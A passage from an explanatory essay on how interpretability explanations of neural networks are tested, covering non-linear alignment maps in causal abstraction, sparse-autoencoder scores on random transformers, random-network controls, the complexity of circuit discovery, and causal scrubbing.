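Some researchers would say that this matters little, because an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and allow people to control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view without fully endorsing it. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that one method of locating variables could activate normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations could still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

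The reply is reasonable when someone has a definite use in mind. A person who wants to turn Scar into Simba can use any of several groups of neurons, and doesn't need to know which one is "the" mechanism. But whether an explanation succeeds depends on what someone wants to predict or control. Both readings of N1 predict XOR correctly on every input, but they lead to opposite predictions about what happens when someone changes N1. To use the pragmatic standard, researchers therefore have to say in advance which inputs and interventions an explanation should cover. An explanation that passes is adequate for those uses, but not necessarily complete.

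## Tests that untrained networks also pass, and tests too costly to run

A test of an explanation is informative only if a wrong explanation can fail it. Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can pass some widely used tests as well as trained networks do. Other tests are strict enough, but running them on a large network would take more computation than anyone has available.

### Translating a network into an algorithm

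The interchange interventions that Méloux and colleagues used on XOR networks belong to a framework called causal abstraction. In this framework, an algorithm is a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

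In a strict version, each variable has its own group of neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually allow an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. Each variable then gets its own part of the list, and researchers swap that part between the base and source inputs instead of swapping neurons. They then convert the result back into activations.

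Researchers train the map until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. They usually take a good match as enough evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this evidence is worthless if there is no limit on the map. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

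- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable one of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

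The proof works because an unlimited map can do the algorithm's computation itself. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them, calculate the variable as the algorithm would, and store the result in one of its output numbers.

Suppose a network computes XOR in some unknown way, and someone claims that it combines "at least one" with "not both". The base input is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). The map converts the base activations into the value 0 for "at least one", plus a record that the input was (0, 0). The swap replaces the 0 with the source's value, 1. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map's designer can choose which activations it converts back into. The designer picks unused activations that make the network output 1, as the formula predicts. The swap then has the predicted effect even if the network never uses "at least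 one". The same trick works for any other XOR formula.

### Untrained language models that pass

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name, Juana.

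With a flexible non-linear map, swaps in models with random weights matched the algorithm 100% of the time, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the problem is wider in practice than the theorem proves. Oddly, the match was worse for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had not learned the task either.

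Sutter and colleagues also studied a small MLP that takes two pairs of vectors and outputs true when the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the intermediate results were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A claim about where a network holds a variable can therefore depend on the kind of map used. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

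The flexible maps had limits. For an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, the match stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the size of their non-linear map. More importantly, the match was poor on the indirect-object task when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. Testing on new names takes little compute and is useful because a map that describes how a model handles names in general should also work for names it wasn't trained on.

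### Is a linear map a fair restriction?

Requiring the map to be linear removes much of the problem. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, including before the first step. The linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

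Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that most researchers already use linear maps. Such a map can rotate the activations but can't calculate much, so a good match should come mainly from the network. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, so the method's results are poor evidence that they do. Researchers have also found exceptions, such as networks that represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

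Sutter and colleagues admit that their results make the linear assumption look attractive, but they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, because a variable that a linear map misses may be present in non-linear form.

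Another option is to count the map as part of the explanation. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations, and some responded by measuring a probe's description length. By that standard, an elaborate map makes the explanation longer, and so worse by the test of brevity. But researchers still have to decide how much extra length a better match is worth. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this and advise doing it case by case.

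### Feature dictionaries for random transformers

Standard scores for feature dictionaries have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance, another kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

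They then had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write descriptions of 100 latents from each dictionary and tested the descriptions in two ways. In fuzzing, the language model is given texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. In detection, it uses the description to pick out the texts that contain activating tokens.

| Measure | Random models compared with trained ones |
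|---|---|
| Fuzzing and detection | Often similar, especially in larger models |
| Reconstruction of activations | Broadly similar |
| Loss recovered | Not meaningful, because a random model predicts text very badly anyway |
| Range of tokens that activate a latent | Narrower, and without the increase in later layers seen in trained models |

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained and random results differed more in the smallest model, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that description scores distinguished trained from random models well.

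Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure the range of tokens each latent responds to. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In one random model, the strongest examples for a latent were all of the word "small". Llama described the latent as responding to adjectives of size. That is broader than the examples support, but such a description can still score well.

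High entropy isn't a sign of quality by itself, because latents in the control had it too. But only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and also matched their descriptions.

The scores may be similar because random networks preserve the sparse structure of language. If an activation is the sum of a few word directions, multiplying it by a matrix gives a sum of a few new directions, and a dictionary may still find one latent for each word. The latents would then describe the random network correctly, but their scores wouldn't be evidence that it learned anything. In toy experiments, passing data through a random MLP also made the data look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

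Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries find nothing extra in trained models. In an earlier study of chess-playing transformers, dictionaries recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare and often tied to particular words.

### Random networks as a control

These results are a good reason to test every interpretability method on random networks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this check into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

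Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B randomised ones. If n of the randomised networks produce an explanation that scores at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (n + 1) / (B + 1)

If four of 99 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. With only one random network, p can't fall below 0.5, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

The result also depends on how researchers randomise the network. Heap and colleagues found that random models whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the model at initialisation did. A researcher who compared only against the model at initialisation might therefore be using a baseline that is too easy to beat. Researchers can also randomise single blocks or use partly trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds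 on this work by examining whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

The non-linear maps for the indirect-object task fail this control, because with them even random models match the algorithm perfectly. The linear maps do better, since their match improved as the model learned the task. Passing the control shows that an explanation captures something the network learned, but not that the explanation is complete, because one that covers only a tiny part of the network could also pass.

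### Finding and checking a circuit

Wang and colleagues could test only a few of the 67 million subsets of their circuit in GPT-2. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that for many questions about circuits, no method can be fast on every network, even one that avoids checking every subset. Like most results of this kind, theirs assume that certain famous problems have no fast solution.

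They study MLPs in which each node of a circuit is a neuron. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the network with all other neurons removed. They prove that:

- Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size for one input is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but every known method for finding one can take exponentially longer as networks grow.
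- Finding one that works for all inputs is harder still. Even after someone proposes a circuit, checking it means ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs, and a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 of them.
- Counting the sufficient circuits for one input is intractable too, so there is little hope of a general method that does for large networks what Méloux and colleagues did for XOR.

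Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Finding one that is nearly the smallest is also hard, since no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

Some useful questions remain easy to answer. A researcher can find neurons that are strongly active on one set of inputs and not on another by running the network and comparing activations. It is also feasible to check whether an output survives every possible removal from a small group of neurons, because the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the group. Yavuz's 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test.

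Adolfi and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of circuit, called quasi-minimal, that is easy to find. It reproduces the network's output on a given input, and the researcher knows at least one neuron in it whose removal would change that output. Many of its other neurons may be useless.

Such a circuit can be found quickly. If removing all the neurons makes the output wrong, then removing them one at a time, in any order, must at some step change the output from right to wrong. The neurons left just before that step are the circuit, and the next one removed is the known breaking point. By repeatedly halving the list, a researcher can find such a step among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs.

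Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, the search method that Makou and colleagues used, suits this easier problem but is unlikely to solve the harder one. This could explain why automatic searches return circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### What hardness implies for real networks

These results are about guarantees for every possible network, including ones built to be difficult, so they don't prove that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of how their networks worked to prove high accuracy over 16.8 million inputs with far less work than brute force.

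Many NP-complete problems are also manageable in practice. Existing programs work reasonably well on the best-known one, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the question about a single input into this form. They can't efficiently translate the question about all inputs, which matters most for completeness.

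Training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, though that evidence comes largely from the mixed results of current search methods, which may also fail for other reasons. They require a sufficient circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, and suggest that allowing small differences might make some problems easier. The theorems apply in part to language models, because transformers contain MLPs.

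### Causal scrubbing

Nobody can check every input and every ablation, so researchers have to sample them. Redwood Research's *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) describes a strict way to do this. An explanation must specify what information is present at each part of the model and how the model combines it. Researchers then swap in values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits did not fully pass this test.

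Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron records only whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. The test can replace that neuron's value with its value on any other text with the same kind of mark. If performance falls, the neuron must carry other information that affects performance.

Redwood Research used the method to refine its account of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether brackets balance.

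A wrong explanation can pass a test that compares averages if its errors cancel. Suppose a model's preference for the right name is 3 + p, where p is +1 on half of the sentences and −1 on the rest, and an explanation omits p as irrelevant. Resampling p from random sentences makes the preference 2 or 4 at random. This changes the preference by 2 on about half of the sentences but leaves the average at 3. A test that compares individual sentences would find the error.

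Errors can also cancel inside the network. Suppose two parts add +z and −z to the same number, and an explanation omits both. If the test replaces both values with those from one other input, they still cancel. If it takes them from two different inputs, where z is 5 and 2, the number changes by 3. The same explanation can pass or fail depending on how the test draws its samples.

Random sampling is also unlikely to find the most harmful combination of replacements, which an adversarial search looks for and a proof has to cover. An explanation in which every activation is relevant and no two inputs are equivalent passes automatically, because it allows no replacements. A good result is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the explanation is also short.

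### What the evidence supports

A test result also has to support the particular claim that someone draws from it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers often move too quickly from one kind of claim to another. They separate several claims that need different evidence:

| What researchers have found | What they still have to show |
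|---|---|
| They can read a variable from the activations | The network uses that variable |
| Changing a part changes the behaviour | What the part computes |
| Several parts have known roles | How those parts depend on one another |

They take many of their examples from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing a region in the brains of zebra finches immediately disrupted the birds' singing. Permanent damage to the region also disrupted singing at first, but the singing then recovered. The temporary silencing had upset other circuits, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. In GPT-2, the backup heads had the opposite effect and made the Name Movers look unimportant.

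Combining interventions can distinguish between explanations that a single intervention cannot. In mice preparing to move, silencing a planning area on one side of the brain disturbed its activity only briefly. When researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and help restore the other. An equivalent experiment on a circuit would be to remove attention heads separately and together, then measure the intermediate values that should change under each explanation.

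Hu and colleagues also say that researchers should treat their choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. For example, someone who finds a neuron that responds to faces should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information. They consider dictionary features underdetermined as mechanisms, because the same activity can be decomposed in different ways. The stable structure may be at another level. Individual latents can change between training runs while the space they span is reproducible, and a circuit's parts can change during training while its algorithm stays much the same.

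This advice would prevent many of the mistaken inferences in the studies above, but it doesn't provide a test for completeness. Hu and colleagues describe a recursive process in which later findings can lead researchers to reconsider the level they started with, but give no rule for when to stop. They also hold that every inference depends on how researchers made their measurements, so anyone claiming that a description is complete would have to specify the inputs, interventions and scores behind that claim.
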